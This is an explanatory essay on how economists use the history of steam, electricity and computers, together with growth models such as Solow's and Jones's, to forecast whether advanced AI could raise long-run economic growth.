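# How economists use past technologies to forecast the economic effects of advanced AI

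## How do economists measure growth, and how fast has it been?

Economic growth is the increase over time in the goods and services that an economy produces. Economists who forecast how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect it mostly reason from earlier technologies. Steam engines, electric motors and computers each changed how people worked, and statisticians have reconstructed what happened to output as they spread. Growth in income per person in the United States has been surprisingly steady, at roughly 2 percent a year since about 1870, through nearly all of those inventions. Many economists expect AI to leave that rate roughly unchanged. Others, using the same few measures, think that machines able to do almost any human work, including research, could push growth to ten times its present rate.

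### GDP and what lies behind it

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Real GDP leaves out changes in prices, so it rises only when the country produces more. Real GDP growth varies widely from quarter to quarter. In the second quarter of 2026, US growth was at an annual rate of 2.2 percent. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put third-quarter growth at 4.3 percent, up from the government's first estimate of 3.4 percent. Averages over long periods are a better guide. The economist James Hamilton's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), published on Econbrowser, put average growth since 1947 at 3.1 percent a year.

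Part of that 3.1 percent reflects population growth. Economists use GDP per person, often called income per person, as a rough measure of living standards, and it has grown by about 2 percent a year. Population growth accounts for the other percentage point, since total GDP growth is roughly the sum of the two rates. A forecast of 3 percent growth would therefore be ordinary for total US output but well above the historical rate for income per person.

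Output can rise because people work more hours, or because firms buy more machines, buildings and software. It can also rise because the same workers with the same equipment produce more. Growth accounting, a method that the economist Robert Solow set out in 1957, separates these sources. The part that more labour and more capital do not explain is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined:

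TFP growth = output growth − (⅓ × capital growth) − (⅔ × labour growth)

The weights are the shares of national income that go to the owners of capital and to workers. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020), a review of the economic theory, explains why. In a competitive market, machines and workers each earn what they add to output, so an input's share of income indicates how strongly output responds to more of it. Capital's share in rich countries has stayed near one third.

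In 2025, for example, the output of private US businesses outside farming grew by 2.6 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). Capital grew by 2.7 percent and, with a weight of one third, contributed 0.9 points. Labour, measured as hours worked adjusted for skill, grew by 1.1 percent and, with a weight of two thirds, contributed 0.7 points. Together the inputs account for 1.6 points of growth, which leaves 1.0 for TFP. The bureau's own estimate of TFP growth is 0.8 points, because it weights the inputs by their actual shares of cost, and capital's share is somewhat more than a third.

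TFP is a leftover, so it includes more than technological change. The bureau also lists efficiency, returns to scale, the movement of resources between uses and "other factors". Moses Abramovitz, an early practitioner, called it a "measure of our ignorance". TFP also excludes some effects of new technology. Software, servers and research spending count as capital, so a boom in building AI systems can raise GDP while TFP stays flat. Hamilton saw a large contribution from AI investment in the third quarter of 2026, but much of the money was spent on imported equipment, which reduced the net effect on American output.

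Economists can also report quite different TFP figures for the same economy. In *The Facts of Economic Growth* (2015), Charles Jones found that output per hour in US private business grew by 2.5 percent a year from 1948 to 2013, and he credited 2.0 points of that, or 80 percent, to TFP. The bureau credits TFP with 0.9 points of the 2.0 percent average annual growth from 1987 to 2025. The periods differ, but much of the gap comes from how the two methods treat capital. When better technology makes it worthwhile to buy more machines, Jones credits the resulting growth to TFP, while the bureau credits it to capital. With a capital share of one third, his method makes TFP's contribution one and a half times as large.

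### A bigger economy or a faster one

Suppose AI lets an economy produce 10 percent more from the same workers and machines, and firms take ten years to adopt it fully. Annual growth rises from 2 percent to about 3 percent for those ten years, then returns to 2 percent. Economists call this a level effect because the economy is permanently 10 percent larger than it would otherwise have been, but ends up growing no faster than before.

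A growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate. If growth rose from 2 to 3 percent and stayed there, income would be 10 percent above its old path after ten years, 63 percent after fifty, and 165 percent after a century. For the first decade, a growth effect looks the same in the data as a level effect, so economists cannot tell from a few good years which one is happening.

A level effect can still be very large. Rinehart (2024), in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, argues against the more dramatic forecasts, yet he would call a doubling of productivity groundbreaking. A doubling spread over thirty years would add about 2.3 percentage points to annual growth, but only for those thirty years.

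Some predictions give growth as a multiple, which can be converted to an annual rate. Income that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year, because 1.047 to the 15th power is about 2. A tenfold rise in 15 years takes 16.6 percent a year. The rate can be this low because each year's growth builds on all the growth before it.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Income after 15 years | Time to grow tenfold |
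|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.35 times the start | 116 years |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 times | 50 years |
| 16.6% | 4.5 years | 10 times | 15 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times | 9 years |

The economist Matt Clancy, whom Rinehart quotes, says that ten years of growth at 20 percent would produce about as much progress as 90 years at 2 percent, enough time in the past to go from covered wagons to rockets.

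### A century and a half at 2 percent

Jones reports that US income per person, adjusted for inflation, rose nearly 17-fold between 1870 and 2014, from about $3,000 to more than $50,000. He plots it on a ratio scale, where each step up the axis is a doubling, so constant growth appears as a straight line. The data stay close to a line of 2 percent growth a year. Even the Great Depression, when income per person fell by nearly 20 percent in four years, had only a temporary effect, and by 1939 the economy was passing its earlier peak.

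US growth has varied somewhat between periods. It averaged 1.76 percent a year from 1870 to 1929 and 2.23 percent from 1929 to 2007. Within the later period, it was faster from 1950 to 1973 (2.5 percent) and slower over the next two decades (1.82 percent). Small differences like these matter in the long run, since income grows almost sixfold in a century at 1.76 percent and ninefold at 2.23 percent. Growth has also been steadiest in the United States, which economists use to represent the "frontier", the richest and most technologically advanced countries. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a long study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) notes that growth in England and in Western Europe as a whole fits a constant rate less well.

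Growth could also fall below 2 percent. A growth accounting exercise in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) found that rising education and a rising rate of investment in new ideas have both added to growth since the 1950s, but neither can keep rising forever.

The growth rate of income per person has risen a great deal since before the Industrial Revolution. According to the estimates that Jones uses, income per person in Western Europe and what became the United States only about doubled between the year 1 and 1820. It then grew by 1.24 percent a year until 1900 and by 1.94 percent a year over the following century.

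### Tasks and substitutes

Many economists explain why growth stayed so steady after 1870, despite so much invention, partly by looking at tasks. A task is a single piece of work within a job or a production process, such as reading an X-ray, checking an invoice or unloading a truck. Machines usually take over some of the tasks in a job and leave others to people. The effect on total output depends on how well more of one task can make up for less of another.

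The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how readily buyers switch between inputs when relative prices change. If one input becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to the rest and buyers use 2 percent more of it relative to the rest, σ is 2. If they use only half a percent more, σ is 0.5. Trammell and Korinek illustrate the range with everyday goods. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, because one is useless without the other. Food and other goods are poor substitutes. Factory-made and handmade goods are good substitutes, so when factory-made goods became cheap, people spent a larger share of their incomes on them.

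When the elasticity of substitution between inputs is below 1, an input that becomes plentiful takes a smaller share of spending, and the inputs that remain scarce limit total output. Computing seems to be an example. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people today have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as people had in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times more productive. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a 2025 talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones said that the share of US GDP paid to computers had fallen from 3 percent to 2 percent in 25 years, even as computers spread everywhere, because their price had dropped faster than their number had grown.

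### Growth that speeds up

Income that grows at a constant rate, even a high one, stays finite, but a growth rate that keeps rising can make income infinite in a finite time. Suppose two economies both start with an income of 100. The first grows at a steady 2 percent a year, so its income doubles about every 35 years and reaches 400 after 70. The second also takes 35 years to double its income, but each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Its income reaches 200 in year 35, 400 in year 52 and 800 in year 61. The doubling times (35 + 17.5 + 8.75 and so on) add up to 70 years, so infinitely many doublings fit in before year 70, when income becomes infinite.

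Such a date is called a singularity. No real economy can reach one because, as Trammell and Korinek acknowledge, basic physics rules out infinite wealth. But they take seriously the possibility that an economy could follow a path of this shape for a while, until land, energy or some other limit slows growth. A singularity in a growth model therefore marks a date by which the model must have stopped working.

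Growth can also keep accelerating forever without a singularity. If the growth rate doubled every 35 years, from 2 to 4 to 8 percent and so on, it would eventually exceed any limit, but income would still be finite at every date. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones call this a "Type I" growth explosion and use "Type II" for infinite output in finite time.

In forecasts, "explosive growth" usually just means very fast growth. Davidson uses the term for growth of more than 30 percent a year in gross world product, the combined GDP of all countries. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a review of the arguments by two researchers at the group Epoch AI, uses a stricter definition, under which world output in a year must exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes growth that only recovers lost output.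 If a disaster cut world output from 100 to 60 and it rose to 80 the next year, growth would be 33 percent but not explosive. An economy that grew at a steady 35 percent a year would meet the definition, even though its growth rate never rose.

The 30 percent threshold for explosive growth is about ten times the world economy's normal growth rate, which has been about 3 percent a year since 1900. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson 2021), a short summary of the longer study, contrasts a world economy that doubles every 20 to 30 years with one that doubles every two or three. Even if US income per person grew three times as fast as it has since 1870, which would astonish most economists, the country would still be far from explosive growth.

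Economists disagree about which part of history AI resembles. In *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), the economist Timothy Taylor discusses Jones's observation that electricity, the combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived without changing the long-run growth rate of the US economy. Taylor suggests that all of these inventions may have been needed just to keep growth at 2 percent. AI would then be the next such invention, and growth would slow without it.

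In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a later version of their review, Trammell and Korinek (2023) argue that constant growth is itself an anomaly over a long enough span. Since the Industrial Revolution clearly raised the growth rate, they see no reason to insist that nothing can raise it again. Jones told his San Francisco audience that he had spent his career on the 2 percent graph and that his bias was towards the pessimistic view, but that he was persuaded the next 25 years could be different. It remains an open question whether AI will keep growth at 2 percent, as electricity and the computer did, or raise it, as the Industrial Revolution did when it brought growth to that rate from almost nothing.

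## Why do standard growth models expect the past two centuries to continue?

Economists built the standard growth models to reproduce steady growth. In 1957 the Cambridge economist Nicholas Kaldor wrote that a satisfactory model had to account for the "remarkable historical constancies" that recent research had found (quoted in Smith 2019). Four years later he listed these constancies, called them "stylized facts" and offered them as a starting point for theory.

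On his list, output per worker and capital per worker both grow at rates that show no trend up or down. The return on capital, the ratio of capital to output and capital's share of GDP also stay roughly level. Capital's share equals the return multiplied by the ratio. If an economy has $3 of capital for every $1 of yearly output, and capital earns 11 percent a year, its owners receive 33 cents of each dollar of output and workers receive the other 67.

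Romer and Jones (2010) point out in *The New Kaldor Facts* that Kaldor's facts came from national income accounts, the statistics behind GDP. In *Growth and the Kaldor Facts*, Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2019) value such facts because they "discipline the modeling choices" of economists. A model in which growth kept speeding up, or in which workers' share of income fell towards zero, would contradict Kaldor's facts. Economists therefore favoured models with a balanced growth path, a state in which output, capital and ideas all grow at constant rates.

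### Technology from outside the model

The best known of these models, from Solow's *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), is older than Kaldor's list. It responded to an earlier theory in which firms could combine workers and machines only in fixed proportions, so a small change in saving could tip the economy into growing unemployment or prolonged inflation. Solow let firms substitute machines for workers, and the instability disappeared. Dimand and Spencer (2008) report in *Trevor Swan And The Neoclassical Growth Model* that Trevor Swan developed the same model independently and published it ten months later, with a fuller analysis of technical progress.

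A common version of the model has one equation for output:

Y = A K^(1/3) L^(2/3)

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is TFP. People save a fixed fraction of their income, and these savings become new capital. Each extra machine per worker adds less output than the last. The capital stock therefore grows faster than the workforce when machines are scarce and more slowly when they are plentiful. If A is constant, capital per worker and income per worker both settle at constant levels.

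Saving more raises the level of income per worker but not its long-run growth rate. If an economy raises its saving rate from 20 to 30 percent of income, income per worker ends up about 22 percent higher than it would have been, and growth then returns to its old rate. Only rising productivity, which Solow's model calls A, can keep income per worker growing, and the model assumes that A rises at a constant rate without explaining why.

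Capital does amplify the effect of A, because a more productive economy saves more in total and capital grows along with output. With the exponents above, income per worker eventually grows one and a half times as fast as A, so TFP growth of 1.33 percent a year gives 2 percent growth in income. But the economist has to supply the 1.33 percent, and taking it from past data will produce a forecast that resembles the past.

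The steady labour share is an assumption too. The equation for output is a Cobb-Douglas function, in which the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is exactly 1, so workers' share of income stays at two thirds however much capital accumulates. In 1956 Solow also tried a formula with an elasticity of 2, which lets machines replace workers more easily. If such an economy is productive enough and saves enough, capital and income per worker rise forever without technological progress. Labour's share of income then shrinks towards zero, which does not match Kaldor's facts.

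### Where technology comes from

Solow's model doesn't explain why A, the level of technology, grows. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, explained that firms pay people to invent things because they expect to profit. He also explained that inventions matter so much for growth because any number of factories can use the same design at once, while only one worker can use a machine at a time.

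In Romer's example, a computer company spends 10,000 hours of engineering on the design of a 20-megabyte disk drive. With one factory and 100 workers, it produces 2 trillion megabytes of storage a year. A second factory and another 100 workers double that, and the company doesn't have to design the drive again. If it had also doubled the design time to 20,000 hours and come up with a 30-megabyte drive, the two factories would produce 6 trillion megabytes, so doubling every input, including the research, would triple the output.

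In Romer's model, research also makes later research easier. An engineer today is more productive than an equally educated engineer a century ago because she can use everything discovered since. Romer assumed that research productivity rises in exact proportion to the stock of knowledge. A constant number of researchers therefore produces a constant growth rate indefinitely, and doubling the number of researchers doubles that rate.

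Romer wrote that unbounded growth is "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He assumed it because he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were diminishing. If they were, growth would slow. He thought his theory could not settle whether they were, and that the question had to be answered with data.

Within a few years, Jones (1995) argued in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* that Romer's link from more researchers to faster growth was inconsistent with the record of the industrialised economies. Since the early 1950s, the number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States had grown more than fivefold. Romer's equation implied that growth should have risen about as much, but it had not risen at all.

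### The ideas production function

Jones kept Romer's account of research but changed how strongly existing knowledge helps. In the notation that many later papers use, the ideas production function is:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

The left side is the amount of new technology per year. A is the existing level of technology, and L now stands for research effort, such as the number of researchers. The constant δ (delta) sets how productive research is overall. If the exponent λ (lambda) is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many advances in a year. If λ is less than 1, they produce fewer than twice as many because some of them repeat each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures diminishing returns to research. If β is zero, existing knowledge helps research as much as Romer assumed. The larger β is, the more effort it takes to raise A by another 1 percent.

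Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

growth of A = δ L^λ / A^β

This rate stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of research effort, and the bottom at β times the growth rate of A. Setting the two equal gives:

long-run growth of A = λ × (growth of research effort) / β

Suppose λ is 1, β is 3 and research effort grows by 4 percent a year. Technology then grows by 4/3, or about 1.33, percent a year. Capital amplifies this growth, as in Solow's model, so income per person grows by 2 percent a year. These round numbers are close to the American record.

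If the country suddenly doubles its number of researchers, and that number then keeps growing by 4 percent a year, growth of A jumps from 1.33 to 2.67 percent. But because A is rising faster, further advances also become harder faster. Growth of A falls to about 1.6 percent after 25 years and keeps falling towards 1.33. The level of technology ends up about 26 percent higher than it would have been without the doubling. In Romer's model, the same doubling would have permanently doubled the growth rate.

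Economists call Jones's version a semi-endogenous growth model. Research inside the model produces growth, but the long-run growth rate depends on how fast the number of researchers can rise, which ultimately depends on population growth, set outside the model. Research effort can outgrow the population for a long time because so few people do research. Jones (2002) reports that the share of American workers in research and development tripled between 1950 and 1993, to just over three quarters of one percent. But that share can't rise forever. If the population in the example grew by 1 percent a year and research effort grew no faster, income per person would eventually grow by half a percent a year.

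Jones fitted his model to a period of steady growth, but on its own the model implies that growth will slow. Forecasts of continued 2 percent growth have to assume something further, such as a longer rise in the share of people doing research or new tools that make researchers more productive.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Jones's argument relied on totals for whole economies. In the late 1990s, *Growth Without Scale Effects* and other papers addressed it by modifying the earlier models to remove the link between a bigger economy and faster growth. In these papers, a larger economy makes more kinds of products and spreads its researchers among them. The number of researchers working on any one product, and their productivity, might then stay about the same, which national totals would not show.

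To test Romer's equation, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, studied particular industries and products. Their method resembles growth accounting. They treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, so they divide the growth rate by the number of researchers to find each researcher's contribution. If the equation were right, this contribution would stay constant.

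Computer chips are the clearest case of falling research productivity in the work of Bloom, Jones and colleagues. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, or around 35 percent growth a year. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the 2017 working-paper version of their study, they calculate that research productivity in chips fell by 6.8 percent a year, halving about every ten years. It fell by about 5 percent a year for crop seeds and at a similar rate for treatments of cancer and heart disease. It also declined in more than 85 percent of the firms in their sample.

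Totals for the whole economy include new products, so they address the argument a defender of Romer could still make, that every product runs into diminishing returns but growth continues because people keep inventing new ones. The working paper measures the results of research by TFP growth. It measures research effort by estimating how many researchers could be hired with the money spent on research and other intellectual property, such as software and films. To do this, it divides that spending by the wages of highly educated workers.

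| United States, 1930s to 2000s | Total change | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort | 23 times as much | +4.3% |
| Research productivity | one 41st as much | −5.1% |

Most of the 41-fold fall in research productivity follows from the 23-fold rise in research effort, because growth did not rise with it. The remainder, a little less than a factor of two, comes from slower TFP growth. *The great productivity stagnation*, by the journalist Warsh, quotes the researchers' summary that American research productivity halves every 13 years. To keep growth constant, the United States would have had to double its research effort every 13 years, but effort grew 4.3 percent a year and so doubled about every 16 years.

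The measurements are rough. TFP can rise without new ideas when workers move to better-run firms, and the American figures leave out research done abroad. Bloom and his co-authors think that reasonable corrections would not change the main result, and they are probably right because the gap is so large. Duplication among researchers also could not explain the gap alone. If λ were one half and β zero, a 23-fold rise in effort would still have raised growth almost fivefold.

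The title *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* is a bit misleading, however. The paper defines an idea as something that raises productivity by a constant percentage, so an invention that adds $100 to everyone's income counts as a smaller idea in a rich economy than in a poor one. It acknowledges that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be more accurate. A later working paper makes this distinction in its title, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. The difference matters less for forecasting growth, since the same percentage gain takes more and more research on either reading.

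### Inventions that kept growth at 2 percent

Falling research productivity supports Taylor's suggestion that the great inventions since 1870 kept growth at 2 percent rather than raising it. Jones suggested the same in slides for a May 2026 talk. An economy that had only the steam engine, or only electricity, would soon have used up the easy improvements. In his San Francisco talk, Jones said AI might let the trend continue for another 50 years.

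Suppose a new technology, such as the computer, makes every researcher twice as productive. In the ideas production function, δ doubles, which has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers. Growth jumps, then returns to its earlier rate over some decades, leaving the economy richer. If research effort is growing too slowly to sustain 2 percent growth, a series of such inventions could make up the difference. Growth would then look steady, and an observer might conclude that none of the inventions mattered much.

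Jones also answers the argument that AI is different because it can do research. In a passage quoted by Conversable Economist, he writes that many earlier inventions automated some of the tasks of creating ideas, for instance through better scientific instruments. Computers now do the long calculations that researchers once did by hand. Automating parts of research has been compatible with 2 percent growth for 150 years.

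This is a good argument against expecting a sharp break from every impressive new tool. Its weakness is that nobody can observe how the United States would have grown without electricity. Growth might have fallen to 1 percent, as the argument requires, or researchers might have found another way to make much of the same progress. Jones qualifies the idea with a "maybe" and calls it pessimistic but possible.

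### Why economists rely on this period

Economists have practical reasons to rely on the last century and a half. National accounts, which measure output, investment and wages consistently, cover much of the twentieth century, and researchers have extended estimates of income back to 1870. Data on research start even later. Bloom and his co-authors could begin their national series only in the 1930s, and for the first two decades they had to take TFP growth from a separate historical reconstruction.

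The United States was also at or near the technological frontier for most of this time, so its long-run growth record comes closer to measuring how fast people can invent new machines and methods. Growth in a poor country is a weaker guide, because it can reach 7 or 8 percent a year while the country adopts technology that already exists elsewhere.

Theory alone doesn't determine whether the parameter β is 0.3 or 3, and that choice changes long-run growth tenfold. Economists therefore choose parameter values that make the model reproduce past data, a procedure called calibration. Jones and Christopher Tonetti, for example, calibrated a model of automation to American data since the 1950s. Their model can still produce much faster growth once machines take over nearly all tasks, so a model that fits the past need not imply 2 percent growth forever.

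### Estimates from an economy that needs people

A calibrated model is most reliable when the future resembles the data used to calibrate it. In every year of the American data, the economy needed people both to produce goods and to do research. Machines took over one task after another, but people always had plenty left to do. Economists therefore can't use these data to estimate directly how an economy behaves when machines can do all the work.

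The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is one parameter that could change. Trammell and Korinek put it at no more than 1 today. While that holds, they argue, adding machines cannot sustain growth unless technology also makes workers more productive, which it has done in rich countries at about 2 percent a year. But the estimates are based on machines that firms could buy in the past. How readily firms replaced clerks with spreadsheets is weak evidence about a machine that could do everything else the clerks did. If the elasticity rose far enough above 1, capital accumulation alone could sustain growth, a case that Solow worked out in 1956 but economists have never observed.

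Research effort raises a similar problem in Jones's model, where it can't outgrow the population forever because researchers are people. Romer distinguished a design, which anyone can copy at trivial cost, from a skill such as the ability to add, which is tied to one person's body. Training a second person to add costs as much as training the first. An AI system that could do research would have a researcher's skills, but people could copy it like any other software. It would still need computers to run on, but a country can build computers much faster than it can raise and educate scientists.

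Even the parameters of the ideas production function are less certain than the good fit suggests. When research effort and technology both grow smoothly, economists can estimate little more than the ratio of λ to β from the data. In the earlier example λ was 1 and β was 3, but values of 0.5 and 1.5 would give the same 1.33 percent growth in technology. If research effort suddenly rose a hundredfold, however, technology would at first grow 100 times as fast with the first pair and 10 times as fast with the second. American research effort took about seventy years to grow 23-fold, so the historical record contains no comparable jump that economists could use to choose between the two pairs.

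Some of the evidence should still apply to AI. Chips became harder to improve because engineers had already made the easier improvements, and an AI system would start with the harder ones that remain. It may search faster or more cheaply than people do, but the falling research productivity that Bloom and his co-authors measured is a reason to expect diminishing returns for AI too. The historical record is therefore a better guide to how hard further progress is than to how much research effort an economy could put into it.

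Solow began his 1956 paper by warning that when a theory's results depend on a "crucial" assumption and that assumption is dubious, the results are suspect. He was criticising the assumption that firms could not replace workers with machines. The models that followed his depend heavily on a limit to that replacement, and the limit was realistic in every year from which economists have estimated them. If AI removes the limit, much of the case for expecting 2 percent growth disappears, even if the equations still hold.

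## How long did steam, electricity and computers take to raise productivity?

Economists who expect AI to affect growth slowly rely most on the examples of steam, electricity and computers, each of which took decades to raise productivity noticeably. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam added most to British growth between 1850 and 1870. The first electric power stations opened in the early 1880s, and American factories made their largest gains from electricity in the 1920s. The microprocessor dates from around 1970, and US productivity growth picked up only after 1995.

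To estimate what a single technology contributed to growth, economists extend growth accounting by treating its equipment as a separate kind of capital. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, did this for Britain by multiplying the growth in steam power per worker by the share of national income that owners earned from steam engines, then adding the savings from producing steam power more cheaply. Between 1800 and 1830, steam power per worker grew by 3.9 percent a year, but that income share was only 0.4 percent. Multiplying the two gives less than 0.02 percentage points of growth a year. A technology can spread quickly for decades and still add little to total growth because it starts as a small part of the economy.

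### Steam

In 1830, six decades after Watt's patent, British steam engines supplied 160,000 horsepower, the same as the country's water wheels, and made up about 1.5 percent of Britain's capital. Water power remained cheaper for many users. Early steam engines worked at low pressure and burned a lot of coal. To do the same work, an engine from before Watt's time needed 30 pounds of coal, a Watt engine needed 12.5, and high-pressure engines needed 5 in the mid-nineteenth century and 2 in the early twentieth.

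High-pressure steam required stronger boilers, and textile mills had no economical design until the early 1840s. A Lancashire mill paid about £20 a year for each horsepower of steam in both 1800 and 1830. The cost then fell to £13 by 1850 and £8 by 1870, and steam power spread much further. Steam's contribution to annual growth in output per worker rose from 0.02 percentage points in 1800–1830 to 0.38 in 1850–1870. Crafts (2004) put the peak of this contribution about a hundred years after Watt's invention.

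Railways accounted for 0.26 of those 0.38 points. They grew faster than stationary engines because Britain invested heavily in them. The Liverpool and Manchester line opened in 1830, and by 1855 the country's railway capital equaled 30 percent of GDP.

Even at its peak, steam explained only part of British growth. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) attributes about a quarter of the growth in income per person between 1830 and 1860 to steam. It also cites an estimate by the historian Nick von Tunzelmann that British national income in 1800 would have been only 0.1 percent lower without Watt's engine.

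These calculations leave out spillovers, the productivity gains that a technology makes possible in other activities but for which its owners are not paid. Crafts thinks steam had few before 1850, since inventors had designed all the major textile machines for other sources of power. Later spillovers may have been larger, as better engines let manufacturers build bigger factories and steamships made it cheaper for countries to specialise. Counting them would raise steam's estimated contribution, but the peak would still fall in the second half of the century.

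### Why factories gained little from electricity at first

The best-known account of electricity's slow start is *The Dynamo and the Computer*, a 1990 article by the economic historian Paul David. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) quotes David's comparison of his own time with 1900. Edison's light bulb was about as old in 1900 as the first microprocessor was when David wrote. By 1900, only 3 percent of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machines.

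The factories of the time needed more than a new source of power. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how one large steam engine or water wheel turned steel shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were running, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

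Manufacturers changed this system in stages:

1. From the 1880s, some replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept all the shafts and belts. They could now bring power from a distant waterfall or coal depot, but the factory floor stayed the same. In some textile mills, a single motor drove more than a thousand looms.
2. In the 1890s, factories began to use "group drive", in which several motors each turned a short shaft for one group of machines. A firm could then run one department and switch off the others. Coal use typically fell by 20 to 25 percent. But fuel was at most about 3 percent of production costs, so the saving was less than 1 percent of the total.
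3. With "unit drive", each machine had its own motor and the shafts disappeared. Firms could arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead and put up lighter buildings. The motors were expensive, because each had to be strong enough for its own machine's heaviest load. Their combined capacity was often five to seven times that of one motor driving the same group.

The main benefit of unit drive was higher output. In 1901, the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers who had switched to electric drive. Output had often risen by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. Such reports probably favour the successes, but they show that engineers understood the advantages about twenty years before most factories had them.

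Existing factories were the main reason for the delay. Mills built around shafts and belts still worked, and David argued that replacing them early did not pay. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design the new plants, one industry at a time. Electricity became much cheaper after about 1914, when large regional power companies expanded. Electric motors supplied 25 percent of the power driving factory machinery in 1909, just over half in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929.

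Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, found faster growth in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

David and Wright attribute only part of the productivity gain to electricity. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages relative to prices were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade before. Employers hired more carefully and kept workers longer. Ford's assembly-line methods were also spreading at the time.

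David and Wright had earlier estimated that unit drive added 2.4 points a year to manufacturing's TFP growth in the 1920s, a little less than half of the total, by comparing industries that adopted it faster and slower. Manufacturing was about 30 percent of the economy, so Crafts used this estimate to attribute about 0.7 points of national growth to spillovers from unit drive. Without those spillovers, his figure for electricity in the 1920s would fall from almost 1 point a year to about 0.3, so much of the size of the most famous delayed productivity boom depends on one statistical estimate.

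### Computers

In July 1987 Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Productivity growth had collapsed as computers spread. US total factor productivity grew by about 1.45 percent a year from 1929 to 1966 and by 0.04 percent a year from 1966 to 1989, according to David's *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000). Some economists thought the statistics mismeasured productivity, and others thought enthusiasts had oversold computers. David argued that the economy was in a long transition to computers, like its earlier transition to electricity.

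Crafts thought that economists had expected too much too soon. He used estimates by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, in which computers, software and communications equipment added 0.68 percentage points a year to US growth from 1974 to 1990. That was already more than steam had contributed in any period, and the slowdown came from the rest of the economy.

Growth in output per hour then rose from 1.54 percent a year in 1991–1995 to 2.43 percent in 1996–2001. The contribution of computers and related equipment doubled, from 0.87 to 1.79 percentage points, an increase as large as the whole rise in productivity growth. More than half of the 1.79 points came from firms using more of the equipment, and the rest came from the equipment industry's rapid progress in making it.

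The revival lasted about a decade. Computers left the economy richer but did not permanently raise its growth rate. Productivity growth slowed again after about 2005, even though smartphones and online services were spreading, and averaged 1.5 percent a year from late 2007 to late 2019. Economists disagree about the reasons. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, mentions weak demand after the financial crisis and Robert Gordon's argument that the inventions with the greatest effect on daily life, such as electric light and running water, came earlier.

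| Technology and starting date | Period | Points added to annual growth | Years since start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain (Watt's patent, 1769) | 1760–1800 | 0.01 | up to 31 |
| Steam | 1800–1830 | 0.02 | 31–61 |
| Steam | 1830–1850 | 0.20 | 61–81 |
| Steam | 1850–1870 | 0.38 | 81–101 |
| Steam | 1870–1910 | 0.21 | 101–141 |
| Electricity, US (power stations, 1881) | 1899–1929 | 0.56 | 18–48 |
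| Electricity | 1919–1929 | 0.98 | 38–48 |
| Computers, US (microprocessor, about 1970) | 1974–1990 | 0.68 | 4–20 |
| Computers | 1991–1995 | 0.87 | 21–25 |
| Computers | 1996–2001 | 1.79 | 26–31 |

All the contributions in the table are from Crafts, but they are not fully comparable. Only the figures for electricity include spillovers. American statisticians also adjust computer prices for quality, so they record a price cut when a machine becomes twice as fast at the same price. Crafts had no quality-adjusted price indexes for steam engines or electric motors. He estimated that the adjustment adds a little under 0.2 points to the figures for computers. Without it, computers' contribution in 1974–1990 would be about 0.5 points, close to electricity's 0.56 points in 1899–1929.

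### General-purpose technologies and the J-curve

In 1995 Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg named technologies of this kind "general-purpose technologies", meaning those that people use across most of the economy, that keep improving, and that lead their users to make further inventions. In a passage that David and Wright quote, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg describe them as "opening up new opportunities rather than offering complete, final solutions". For example, electric motors made better factories possible, but people still had to design those factories.

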